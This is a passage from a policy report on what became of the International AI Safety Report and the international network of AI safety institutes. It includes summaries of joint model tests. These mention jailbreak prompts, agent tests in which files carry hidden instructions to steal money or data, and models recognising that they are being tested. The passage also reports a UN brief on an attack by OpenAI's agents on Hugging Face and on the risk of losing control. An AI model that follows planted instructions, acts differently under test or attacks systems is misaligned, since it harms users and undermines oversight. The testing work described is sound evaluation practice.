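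No government can block a sentence in Bengio's report, which helps to explain how the team produces an edition in about a year. The tradeoff is that the governments on the panel have committed themselves to very little. The 2026 edition states that the panel gave only technical feedback, and that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

### One finding in three editions

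A series of reports is more useful than separate ones if readers can follow a question from one edition to the next. All three editions, for example, cover how fast AI will improve.

The interim report of May 2024 found that experts disagreed about the pace of progress, with some expecting it to be slow and others rapid or extremely rapid. Bengio wrote in his foreword that they disagreed especially about the capabilities of systems that didn't exist yet.

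The first full edition kept this finding in almost the same form. Results for o3 came out after the edition was written but before it was published, and Bengio noted that the model outperformed many human experts, though not all, on some tests. Experts still disagreed, but one of the slower forecasts, that models would take some time to do well on this kind of reasoning test, had just proved wrong.

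The 2026 edition gives the same three possibilities and adds a date and reasons. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that progress between now and 2030 could slow or level off, perhaps because of shortages of data or energy. It could also continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

They also had better evidence on recent progress. They estimated that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. The same systems still failed at some simple tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture.

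The evidence changed a lot in under two years, but the headline finding hardly changed. A forecast covering everything from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration arguably can't turn out wrong, and so doesn't help a minister much. But Bengio's team has to report disagreement among experts rather than settle it, and the experts still disagreed. The measured change from one year to the next is probably more useful to a minister, because it gives some idea of how quickly a policy might go out of date.

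The 2026 edition opens with a list of seven developments since the previous one, which lets readers compare the two. One is growing concern about biological weapons, after several companies released new models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models might help novices make such weapons. Another is that safety testing has become harder, because models more often detect when they are being tested.

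The report's narrower scope leaves out copyright and AI's environmental impact, so readers can't use it to follow how the evidence on either has changed since 2025. The first edition after the Paris summit omitted the environment, even though that summit had put AI's energy use on the agenda. The chair can drop subjects without asking the next host. This protects the report from changes of theme, but it can also mean that the report doesn't match what a host wants to discuss.

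### Who runs it and who pays

The report, unlike the summits, has a secretariat. The secretariat recruits the writers, convenes the panel, collects and coordinates the panel's comments, and is responsible for delivering the report on time. For the 2026 edition it had 14 named staff. Nine worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and five at Mila, a research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded.

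The AI Security Institute is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so most of the report's permanent staff are British civil servants. The department commissioned the report, and the British state owns the 2026 edition, though anyone may reuse the text under an open licence. The secretariat's contact address is at the department and still contains the report's original name, "State of Science".

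The report's production is gradually becoming less British in some ways. The British government has withdrawn its web page for the 2025 edition and moved the report to a separate website, where the team publishes new editions and updates. Mila's staff share the administrative work. But the Office of the Chair, in its press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, still described the report as commissioned by Britain, with a secretariat in a British institute.

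Thirty governments agreed to support the report, but neither the 2024 rules nor the British government's page on the 2025 edition gives a budget. Britain clearly pays for its own nine staff. It isn't clear who pays for the five at Mila, or how much the writers receive, if anything.

Since the Paris summit, the report has met the third test of continuity, which is that someone other than the host owns and funds it. France and India didn't have to find staff or money for the editions that came out before their summits, and neither could have stopped one by losing interest. Britain, which owns the report, was a host only at the first two summits, as sole host at Bletchley Park and co-chair at Seoul.

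The Paris summit is the best evidence that keeping the report separate from the summit declaration works. Britain published the first full edition on 29 January 2025 and refused to sign the declaration two weeks later. The dispute didn't affect the report, and Bengio's team started planning the next edition that same month.

The report is vulnerable because it depends on one government's budget, as many of the nuclear security programmes did. Mila could perhaps take on more of the work if Britain withdrew, but it would need another source of funding, and the British state owns the rights to the editions published so far.

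Britain agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed", and said that Bengio would remain chair for 2025. The secretariat's term has no end date, and nobody is responsible for finding the new home by a particular summit. Bengio also chaired the February 2026 edition, although no term for him beyond 2025 has been published.

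An open-ended promise has the advantage that it doesn't lapse if a summit fails to renew it. A fixed end date would have put the question of a permanent home on some host's agenda. Britain can instead keep running the report for as long as its ministers are willing to pay for it, but they could also end it at an ordinary budget review without any summit's approval.

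## Did later hosts use the International AI Safety Report?

The report came out before every summit after Bletchley Park, but ministers can still ignore it. So far only the Seoul summit's official texts refer to it. A host can also use the report by giving it time on the programme.

| Summit | Reference to the report in the official texts | Presence at the summit |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | yes, in the ministers' statement and an annex to the leaders' declaration | interim version, out shortly before |
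| Paris, February 2025 | none | presentation by Bengio's team |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | none | panel discussion, the day after leaders settled the declaration |
| Geneva, June 2027 | no text yet | not yet known |

### The report in the summit texts

In Seoul, the leaders did not mention the safety report in the main text of their declaration, although they looked forward there to a different report, from the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI. The safety report appears in the annex, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). There, the leaders of ten countries and the EU said they intended to use assessments like it "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". No later summit has come this close to promising that governments would act on the report, though "where appropriate" leaves each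 government free not to.

In their statement (the Australian government has a copy), the ministers who met the next day noted the interim version, looked forward to the full report before the Paris summit, and resolved "to advance future evidence-based reports on AI risk".

The full edition came out 12 days before the Paris summit, but the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) doesn't mention it. The signatories commended the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They also wanted more evidence about AI, but on France's themes. They welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency, and planned a network of observatories on AI and jobs. They didn't draw on the 2025 edition's section on the environment.

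Bengio's team presented the report at the Paris summit, though it isn't clear whether this was part of the official programme. DSIT, the British technology ministry, had predicted in January that the findings would "inform crucial discussions" there. They may have done so in private, but there is no sign of this in the summit's statement.

A year later the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report made much the same prediction about New Delhi, and the result was similar. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) does not mention the report or any earlier summit. The closest it comes is a remark that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". A revised draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February also leaves out the report and is nearly identical to the final text, so the omission was not a last-minute change.

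The report had an hour-long session in New Delhi on the morning of 20 February. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) transcribes the session, which brought together Bengio, Singapore's digital minister Josephine Teo, the director of Britain's AI Security Institute and two of the report's senior advisers. It isn't clear whether the session was part of the official programme. It came too late to affect the declaration, which leaders finalised on 18 and 19 February, according to The Hans India's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted*.

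The session suggests that the report is most useful to governments that can't question AI developers directly, because it gives them an independent summary of the risks. Teo compared AI to aviation. Singapore makes no aircraft, she said, but it runs a major airport and so has to care how other countries build and maintain them. Her government likewise depends on AI models from abroad.

Geneva has no outcome text yet. The report would clearly fit one of Switzerland's two priorities, the trustworthy and safe use of AI. The Swiss ambassador has also promised to build on the outcomes of all four earlier summits, which ought to include the report, but that promise is too general to commit the Swiss to anything in particular. The motion in the Swiss parliament to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit would probably do more to get the report used, because the report's findings are the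 most natural starting point for discussing those risks.

### Which governments backed it

Governments back the report by nominating someone to its advisory panel. According to the UK government, 30 countries did so for the first full edition, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD. For the 2026 edition, Bengio gives 29 countries and the same three organisations. The press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report counts countries and organisations together, so its total of "over 30" doesn't reveal the loss of one country.

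Bengio confirmed when the 2026 edition came out that US officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. They gave no public reason at the time, and the Department of Commerce, which appears in the 2025 edition, didn't respond to a request for comment.

The US may have declined to back the report because officials disliked something in the text, or because the administration was withdrawing from international commitments in general, as it did in January when it left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. The US endorsed the New Delhi Declaration about two weeks after declining to back the report, which counts against the second explanation. However, that declaration asked for so little that it was much easier to accept.

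There is only weak evidence that India left the report out of its declaration to win US endorsement. The Paris statement also left it out, at a time when the US still backed the report, and the US refused to sign that statement anyway. A simpler explanation is that neither host considered the report central to its summit.

### The UN's scientific panel

In the same Paris statement, the signatories reaffirmed their commitment to a different source of scientific advice, a UN panel on AI. Governments had agreed to create it in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the General Assembly approved the panel's terms in August 2025, along with those of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments would discuss the panel's work.

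The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) in February 2026 for three-year terms. They came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026). Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The members first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online.

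That report covers AI's benefits as well as its dangers in seven areas, including the economy, human rights, education, farming and child safety. The central warning in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

The panel presented its findings to governments at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The UN had prepared for the meeting with six months of consultations and more than 1,500 written submissions. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of four themes, alongside AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, and human rights. Two established UN gatherings on AI and the information society followed that week, according to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development.

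| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | agreement at the Bletchley Park summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution 79/325, 2025 |
| Subject | emerging risks of the most capable general-purpose AI | opportunities, risks and impacts of AI |
| Policy recommendations | none | none |
| Authors | over 100 experts, with writers chosen by the chair | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly |
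| Role of governments | nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | appoint the members, who then take no instructions |
| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute and Mila | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
| Guaranteed audience | none | the Global Dialogue |
| Latest report | February 2026 | July 2026 (preliminary) |
| Next report | no date announced | due for the Dialogue in New York, May 2027 |

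The UN panel clearly has a firmer legal basis than the International AI Safety Report. It has a mandate to produce a summary report every year and present it at the Global Dialogue, so it doesn't depend on a host's interest. No summit host has any duty to let Bengio's team present its report.

The panel's practical arrangements are less solid. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, calls the founding resolution vague. Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, and they didn't settle how the panel should make its own rules. He also writes that they didn't want to give the secretariat to the UN's digital technology office and preferred to draw on several UN agencies. That office ended up coordinating the secretariat, with help from other agencies'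 staff. The panel also depends on donors to produce its yearly report, and it thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and a private foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund, for contributions that it couldn't have worked without.

### Does the UN panel make the summit report redundant?

The argument for redundancy is fairly strong on paper. Both groups summarise existing research every year and avoid recommendations, and Bengio chairs both. The UN report covers a wide range of subjects, but its main topic is also general-purpose AI. The UN panel includes experts from every region, and all UN member states can use its findings, including those not invited to Bletchley Park. The Paris signatories also wanted new bodies to avoid "duplication", and two expert groups that need the same people's time are a fair example.

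Bengio's team narrowed the 2026 edition to emerging risks, partly to leave wider social questions to the UN. The narrower scope allows more depth. The 2026 edition has 220 pages on risks from the most capable systems, while the UN's preliminary report has about 40 pages of text on topics from breast-cancer screening to cyberattacks. The UN nominates a member of the summit report's advisory panel, which suggests that its officials see some value in having both reports.

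The division is already starting to blur, however. In September 2026 the UN panel published its first thematic brief, a short paper on a single subject. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, the subject was the summer's attack on the Hugging Face platform by OpenAI's agents, and the panel warned that humans might one day be unable to stop AI systems. Loss of control over advanced AI falls within the summit report's narrower scope. The brief also served the purpose of a Key Update, at a time when governments were paying attention. On the same day, 22 countries adopted a declaration calling for AI to remain under human control, and the UN secretary-general publicly supported the panel's work.

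The two bodies still differ in how carefully they check what they publish. Oweke notes that the UN panel's thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The summit report goes through two rounds of outside review, including by AI companies. Oweke also counts four of the UN panel's 40 members whose main jobs are at big American technology firms, although the United Nations describes the members as independent of any government, company or institution.

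The UN panel also depends less on governments taking part. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and two of them are American, so the US can't withdraw from it as it did from the summit report's advisory panel. This matters because the US has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, by the UN panel's figures. The US government may still ignore the findings.

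On balance, the summit report still adds something the UN panel's work doesn't, mainly depth on severe risks. That could change once the UN panel has had a full year to write a report. The panel's next report is due in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit. If the summit report comes out in February as usual, the Swiss will have a UN report a few weeks old and a summit report four months old.

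A merger is also possible. When Britain promised to keep running the secretariat for now, DSIT's press release listed the UN's Global Digital Compact among the discussions that would inform the choice of a permanent home. Moving the report to the UN would give it a legal mandate and a regular audience. But the chair might lose the freedom to pick specialist writers and settle the wording, which is largely why the report can cover contested risks in such detail.

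### Did it change any decisions?

There is little evidence that later hosts used the report. None of the summit texts links a law, a code of practice or a safety rule to its findings. The leaders in Seoul said they intended to use it in their policies, but they did not arrange to report on whether they had.

The UN panel's preliminary report cites the First Key Update. This is only modest evidence that other official work draws on the summit report, since Bengio leads both the panel and the summit report, and the update is one of 386 entries in the bibliography.

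At the New Delhi session, Teo described a Singaporean law that requires online services to remove harmful AI-generated images once someone has notified them. She raised it in connection with Bengio's remarks on misuse, but she didn't credit the report, and her government had passed the law the year before. The AI Security Institute, whose director described its testing of new models, works on many of the same risks as the report. But its staff also run the report's secretariat, so it's hard to tell which influenced the other. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official and one of the report's senior advisers, called for more political will to act on the findings, which suggests that governments weren't already acting on them.

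The report could still have influenced officials without leaving a public trace, perhaps through the civil servants on its advisory panel. But such influence doesn't depend on the summits, so it is weak evidence of how well one host takes over from another.

### Recognition and new tasks

The second test of continuity is whether the next host recognised the report. South Korea did, while France and India at most gave it a place at their summits. Both were willing to have Bengio attend, but neither got governments to agree on any statement about his findings. The report could survive this lack of interest because Britain pays for the secretariat, but it would probably lose its influence on ministers, who have nothing to follow up at home if they have agreed to nothing about it.

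The fourth test is whether the report led to a new task for the next summit. The ministers in Seoul passed it on with the Paris summit as its deadline and a general resolve to support later reports. The official texts from Paris and New Delhi contain no request for another edition. Later editions came out because Britain and Bengio's team chose to continue, so no host is formally waiting for a third. In New Delhi, Bengio promised to keep supporting such reports, but that was a personal commitment, not one from the governments.

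The ban on recommendations also makes it harder for a summit to draw tasks from the report. At the New Delhi session, Bengio suggested that scientists could set out several policy options and their likely consequences without choosing between them. A host could then put the options on the agenda, and the next edition could cover what had happened in the countries that tried them. Some governments may resist the change, because even a neutral list of options would bring the report closer to the policy disputes that its original terms excluded.

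## What became of the safety institute network begun at Seoul?

The Seoul summit also led to a network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study and test advanced AI. The network still exists and has the same ten members it had at launch, but it has changed its name, narrowed its work and moved away from the summits.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

US officials date the Network to the Seoul summit. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced its launch there, according to *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024), a notice from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute. But in the Statement of Intent they agreed in Seoul on 21 May 2024, leaders expressed only a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They set no date, named no members and made no provision for staff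 or money.

The leaders listed things their institutes might do together, such as sharing information about models, monitoring harms and safety incidents, and building tests and datasets. They also intended to "report progress", but did not say to whom. Of these ideas, the members have taken joint testing furthest.

The Network started six months later, at a meeting the US Commerce and State Departments hosted in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. All of them except Kenya had signed the Seoul statement. Germany and Italy had also signed it but didn't join the Network.

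Presidents and prime ministers agreed the Seoul statement, but the Network's members are institutes and offices. Germany and Italy probably did not join because they had no such body to represent them. They still have an indirect link through the EU, whose AI Office is a member. Kenya's membership matters because the other nine members are all rich.

### How the Network runs

The members set out their aims in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024). They describe themselves as technical organisations and the Network as a forum, and they chose four priorities:

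- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI
- common best practices for testing, including joint tests
- shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results
- including countries in all regions and at all levels of development

Each priority in the mission statement is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member has to share anything. The statement provides for no secretariat or common budget, and each institute works under its own government's mandate. NIST's fact sheet, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, promised that members would discuss governance, structure and how often to meet in San Francisco, but the mission statement covers none of these.

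The Network first worked on model testing, risk assessment, and AI-generated content such as fake images. Its members agreed that good risk assessment should have six qualities, including transparency and reproducibility, but they left the harder question of how to put these into practice for later.

The launch also came with "more than $11 million" from individual governments and foundations for research on AI-generated content. None of it was for running the Network. The figure counts only one year of South Korea's four-year contribution, and including all four years would bring the total to about $16.7 million. The largest first-year sum was $3.8 million from USAID, the American foreign-aid agency, for AI work in poorer countries generally, of which this research was only one part. The Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025, so it is doubtful how much of this money reached researchers.

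The US institute was the first chair. Donald Trump became president two months after the launch, and the Network seems to have gone without a settled leader for a while. Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, notes in slides about the Network that the chair was undecided from the Paris summit in February 2025 until July. Britain became "Network Coordinator" that December. The title is vaguer than chair, and in 2026 the coordinator has mainly led the drafting of shared guidance. No successor for 2027 is public yet.

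The Network has met at least five times.

| Date | Place | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 20–21 November 2024 | San Francisco | mission statement and first joint test |
| 11–12 February 2025 | Paris, at the time of the AI Action Summit | second joint test |
| July 2025 | Vancouver | third joint test |
| early December 2025 | San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS | new name, UK as coordinator |
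| July 2026 | Seoul, alongside the machine-learning conference ICML | first best-practice document |

The Paris meeting is the only one of these that coincided with a summit. The members planned another for New Delhi in February 2026, to agree priorities for the next phase of their work. It isn't clear whether that meeting took place, and Britain's account of the Seoul meeting five months later doesn't mention it. Research conferences are a sensible place for technical staff to meet, since many of them would be there anyway, but ministers don't attend them.

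### What the members tested together

Joint tests are the most concrete thing the Network has produced. Several institutes test the same AI models, compare the results and work out why they differ. The members have published three of these exercises, all aimed more at improving testing methods than at ranking the models.

| Exercise | Results presented | Models | What the institutes tested | Leaders |
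|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | school maths, reading comprehension, general knowledge in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore |
| Multilingual safety | February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | responses to harmful requests in ten languages | Singapore, with Japan |
| Cybersecurity, part of the same exercise | February 2025 | Mistral Large | two sets of cybersecurity tasks | UK |
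| Agents: data leaks and fraud | July 2025 | two unnamed models | about 150 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore |
| Agents: cybersecurity | July 2025 | two unnamed open models | two sets of cybersecurity tasks | UK |

#### The pilot

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran the same tests on Meta's Llama model, and they met weekly to compare notes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the results.

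The American, British and Singaporean teams tested the same model on the same school maths problems, but their scores at first differed by more than five percentage points. They shared their code, read through the model's answers together, and traced the differences to how each team's software picked the final answer out of the model's text and to limits on how long the model could reason. After the fix, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8. The original gap could easily have been mistaken for a real difference between two models.

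The reading test included questions with no answer, to see whether the model would make one up. The teams deliberately wrote different prompts for this test, and scores ranged from 73.3 for Britain to 82.7 for the US, whose team had spent more time on its prompt. A test score therefore reflects the tester's effort as well as the model's ability.

The US institute, working alone, ran the test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Swahili and Yoruba. When the members discussed the results, they concluded that they needed native speakers to test other languages properly.

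#### Ten languages

The multilingual test followed from that, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) is the full report. The institutes started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. They translated these into nine languages, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran all of them on the two models and used a third model to judge the answers. Institute staff then judged the answers in the languages they knew, and their judgment overrode the judging model's where the two disagreed.

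The safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but every language was within roughly 10 to 15 percent of the English result. They were weakest against jailbreaking and strongest in protecting intellectual property. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions.

The results are only indicative, because Singapore ran each test once and few people checked the answers in most languages. Literal translation also caused problems. For example, an English name left in a Japanese prompt makes the prompt less realistic and the test less useful. Vij and colleagues name the two models but don't reveal which results belong to which. The report therefore can't help a government choose between them, though a government could learn a lot from it about how to run its own test.

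The UK led a smaller cybersecurity strand, which tested Mistral Large. One of the two sets of tasks was France's own, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Japan and South Korea translated the tasks to see whether the model's skills depended on the language.

#### Agents that leak data or commit fraud

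By mid-2025 the members had moved on to testing AI agents. The results of this third joint exercise came out to accompany the Vancouver meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the full report in *International Joint Testing Exercise*.

For the strand on data leaks and fraud, Singapore gave two models simulated tools, such as email or a file reader, and set them three kinds of task. In some, the user openly asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a file or website the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send away the user's money or private data. The rest were harmless but vague, such as a request to email someone when several contacts had the same name. A safe agent would refuse the harmful request,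 ignore the hidden instruction, and ask which contact the user meant.

The larger model passed about 46 percent of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23 percent. Both rates are low, but failing a task didn't always mean doing harm. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task, or couldn't get its tools to work on a vague one. When tested in English, agents failed to carry out around 30 percent of the harmless tasks. The pass rates therefore combine harmful behavior with failures on harmless tasks, and a more capable agent might score higher or might carry out more of the harmful requests.

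The judging models did worse than in the multilingual test. Their verdicts differed from people's on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judging models classed the request as harmless. In a few cases, the agent's output suggested that the agent had recognised the test as a simulation, which makes it harder to infer how it would behave in real use.

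#### Agents that solve hacking problems

Britain, the EU and Australia ran the cybersecurity strand. They tested two models, varying one setting at a time to find out which of the tester's choices affect the score. The choice of tasks mattered most, and most of the other choices made little difference. Rewording the prompt or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, made one of the models perform worse.

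For an institute with a small budget, the most useful findings from the three exercises are probably the ones that can save money. Seah and colleagues found that doubling one model's text allowance hardly improved its success rate, even though the model had run out in about 81 percent of its failed attempts at the harder set of tasks. Repeating each task ten times instead of five didn't make the results noticeably more certain either.

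#### Who does the testing

All ten members have taken part in the joint tests, but not in equal roles. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the three reports on the tests to record what each institute did. Singapore and the UK led part of every exercise. The US helped lead the pilot, but in the multilingual exercise it only commented on some of the cybersecurity analysis. It had no recorded role in the agent exercise, although the cybersecurity strand used test software that the American institute had written.

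Kenya wrote ten new fraud and phishing tasks for the agent exercise and translated the whole set into Kiswahili. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules, and there is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the exercises. The models used as judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the staff best placed to notice the mistakes had little control over the scoring. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one strand.

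Money doesn't fully explain this division of labour, because Canada is rich and also has no record of running a model. The institutes may have agreed to specialise, but the reports don't show whether they did. Either way, the joint tests depend heavily on Singapore and Britain, and the other members would have difficulty replacing either if it lost interest.

### Three new names in a year

In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the UK became the first to drop the word "safety" when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. In June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He asked it to develop guidelines for the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards.

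The Network also changed its name in December. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that it had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and that Britain would coordinate it. The official reasons were the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The word "safety" appears in the announcement only as part of the old name.

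Singapore, Canada and Australia still call their institutes AI safety institutes, and Australia's took part in the Network's work in 2026 under that name.

### From joint tests to guidance

The Network's work has changed along with its name. No joint exercise by the whole Network has appeared since July 2025. Singapore and South Korea have tested agents together on 12 routine tasks in areas such as customer service. Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* reports that an agent can complete a task correctly and still mishandle private data.

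The Network as a whole has concentrated on written guidance. In February 2026, a few days before the New Delhi summit, it published UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which lists eight points the members agreed on. For instance, they agreed that testers should decide what a test is for before running it and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat it. They also agreed that testers should consider different languages and cultures, a point directly linked to the multilingual exercise.

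One question that the members and companies at the San Diego meeting left open was whether testers should use a "risk model", an explanation of how the ability they are measuring could lead to real harm. There is a reasonable case against requiring one, because some tests only measure general ability. But risk assessment had been one of the Network's three main topics a year earlier, and now its members couldn't agree on whether a test needed to be connected to a risk.

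The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first full guide, *Best Practice* (2026), in July. The guide is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test AI models for businesses and governments. It covers automated tests, in which software or another AI model marks the answers, and is written for evaluators who will use existing tests rather than write new ones.

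The guide takes an evaluator through the work in order:

1. Decide what the test is for and define exactly what it should measure.
2. Look through the available tests. Reject any that are too easy to separate the best models, and watch for questions that the models may have seen in training.
3. Choose the prompts, settings and scoring rules. The scoring should be the same for every model, but the prompts may need to vary if the aim is to find out the most that each model can do.
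4. Check the automated marking against human judgement on a sample of answers.
5. Run the test, keep records and look for bugs.

Much of this matches what the members had already learned from their own exercises. In the pilot they saw how much prompts and bugs can change a score, and in the later exercises they found that a judging model needs checking. The guide may also be useful legally in the EU, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to show that their tests are valid and reproducible.

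However, the guide leaves out several types of test that matter a great deal for severe risks: attempts to break through a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also leaves most of the special problems of testing agents to other publications. The Network may cover these areas in future.

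Individual members have also taken up some of the open questions from February. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises three of their papers. Singapore wrote about testing a complete AI product rather than only the model inside it, and France about what to test first when money and time are short. Canada argued for publishing as much as possible about a test, except details that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system.

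### A retreat from safety, or a way to keep the US?

The simplest reading of the new name is that the members have given up on safety. The trade news service MLex suggested this in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The members' work also supports this reading, since they have gone from testing models for harmful behaviour to publishing advice for testing companies. AI-generated content and risk assessment, two of the three topics from San Francisco, have disappeared from the Network's announcements.

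A more charitable reading is that the members narrowed the Network's work to something the Trump administration could support, and the timing fits. The US refused to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025 and stayed out of the joint test that July. In December it hosted the San Diego meeting where the new name was confirmed, and it has remained a member since. That same winter it dropped off the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, which had kept "safety" in its title.

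The US also seems to want to stay in the Network, since it claims to have founded it. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding the Network in 2024, though CAISI had a different name then, and leaves out the Network's old name. NIST says the US takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence", and promises to keep advocating for US interests in the Network.

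The US has also had a lot of influence over the new work. The Network's first guide builds mainly on a draft by the American institute that NIST had published for comment earlier in the year. The institute had no recorded role in the last joint test, a year before the guide.

This doesn't prove that the members changed the name to please Washington. No government has publicly given that as a reason, and Britain had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name four months before the US did. The Network's interest in methods isn't new either. In the pilot, the members wanted to learn about the testing process rather than publish findings about Llama.

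The Network did narrow its focus, and this probably made it easier for the US to stay. Most of the leading AI developers are American, so a testing network without the US would have much less contact with them. Whether the narrowing was worth it depends on what the members do with the arrangement. Better methods reduce risks only if someone uses them to test for dangerous behaviour, and the Network itself has published no such test since the change. The best evidence in the next year or so will be whether its planned guidance on agents covers harmful behaviour or only how well agents perform.

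### The hosts no longer belong

Britain, South Korea and France, which hosted the first three summits, all belong to the Network. The next three hosts, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, are not on the list of members that the British institute published in July 2026. The Network has had the same ten members since its launch, although adding countries was one of its original priorities.

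India's absence from the network is the most striking. It announced its own AI safety institute in January 2025, which could in principle have joined. The members have also tested models in Telugu and Hindi without help from an Indian institute, and the automated judges did particularly badly in both languages.

Because of this separation, a new host can't do the Network much damage. Switzerland doesn't have to fund the Network and couldn't close it or change its plans. The members renamed it two months before the New Delhi summit, and India had no formal say in the decision. The changes in theme from one host to the next have therefore not affected the Network, though the change of government in Washington has.

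The disadvantage is that the hosts have little reason to use the Network. A French minister preparing the Paris summit could ask colleagues in France's own institute what the Network had found, and could present the results partly as a French achievement. Switzerland isn't a member, so a Swiss minister has no such colleagues to ask and gets no credit for the results. Switzerland could invite the Network to Geneva, but the members can't insist on a place in the programme. The hosts are closer to the International AI Safety Report, because all three can nominate someone to its advisory panel.

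### How the Network does on the four tests

The Network has a decent record of delivery. The leaders in Seoul set no date for it, but it was running within six months. *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), confirms that the multilingual results were ready for Paris. In February 2026 Britain promised detailed guidance later in the year, and it came out in July. The main doubt is whether the members ever agreed on the shared principles on AI-generated content that the US had hoped to present in Paris.

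Successive summit hosts have given the Network less recognition. France was a founding member and contributed to the tests, and the Network was in Paris at the time of its summit, but the summit statement didn't name the Network. India had less of a connection to the Network, and the planned New Delhi meeting is the only sign that it had any place at India's summit.

The Network does best on ownership. Ten governments pay for their own institutes, so it doesn't rely on the host, or mainly on one government's budget as the safety report does. Its lack of common funds makes it hard to shut down, but nobody has to make up the work if a member does less. When American leadership lapsed in 2025, the institutes carried on and published a joint test that July, mostly thanks to Singapore and Britain.

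The network is weakest at setting tasks for the following summit. The pilot was explicitly a step towards the Paris summit, and the members planned their early work around its date. Since then they have set their own tasks, and no summit has assigned them any. Their next task is the guidance on testing AI agents, which has no published deadline and no connection to the Geneva summit.

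## Did companies publish the safety frameworks they promised by Paris?

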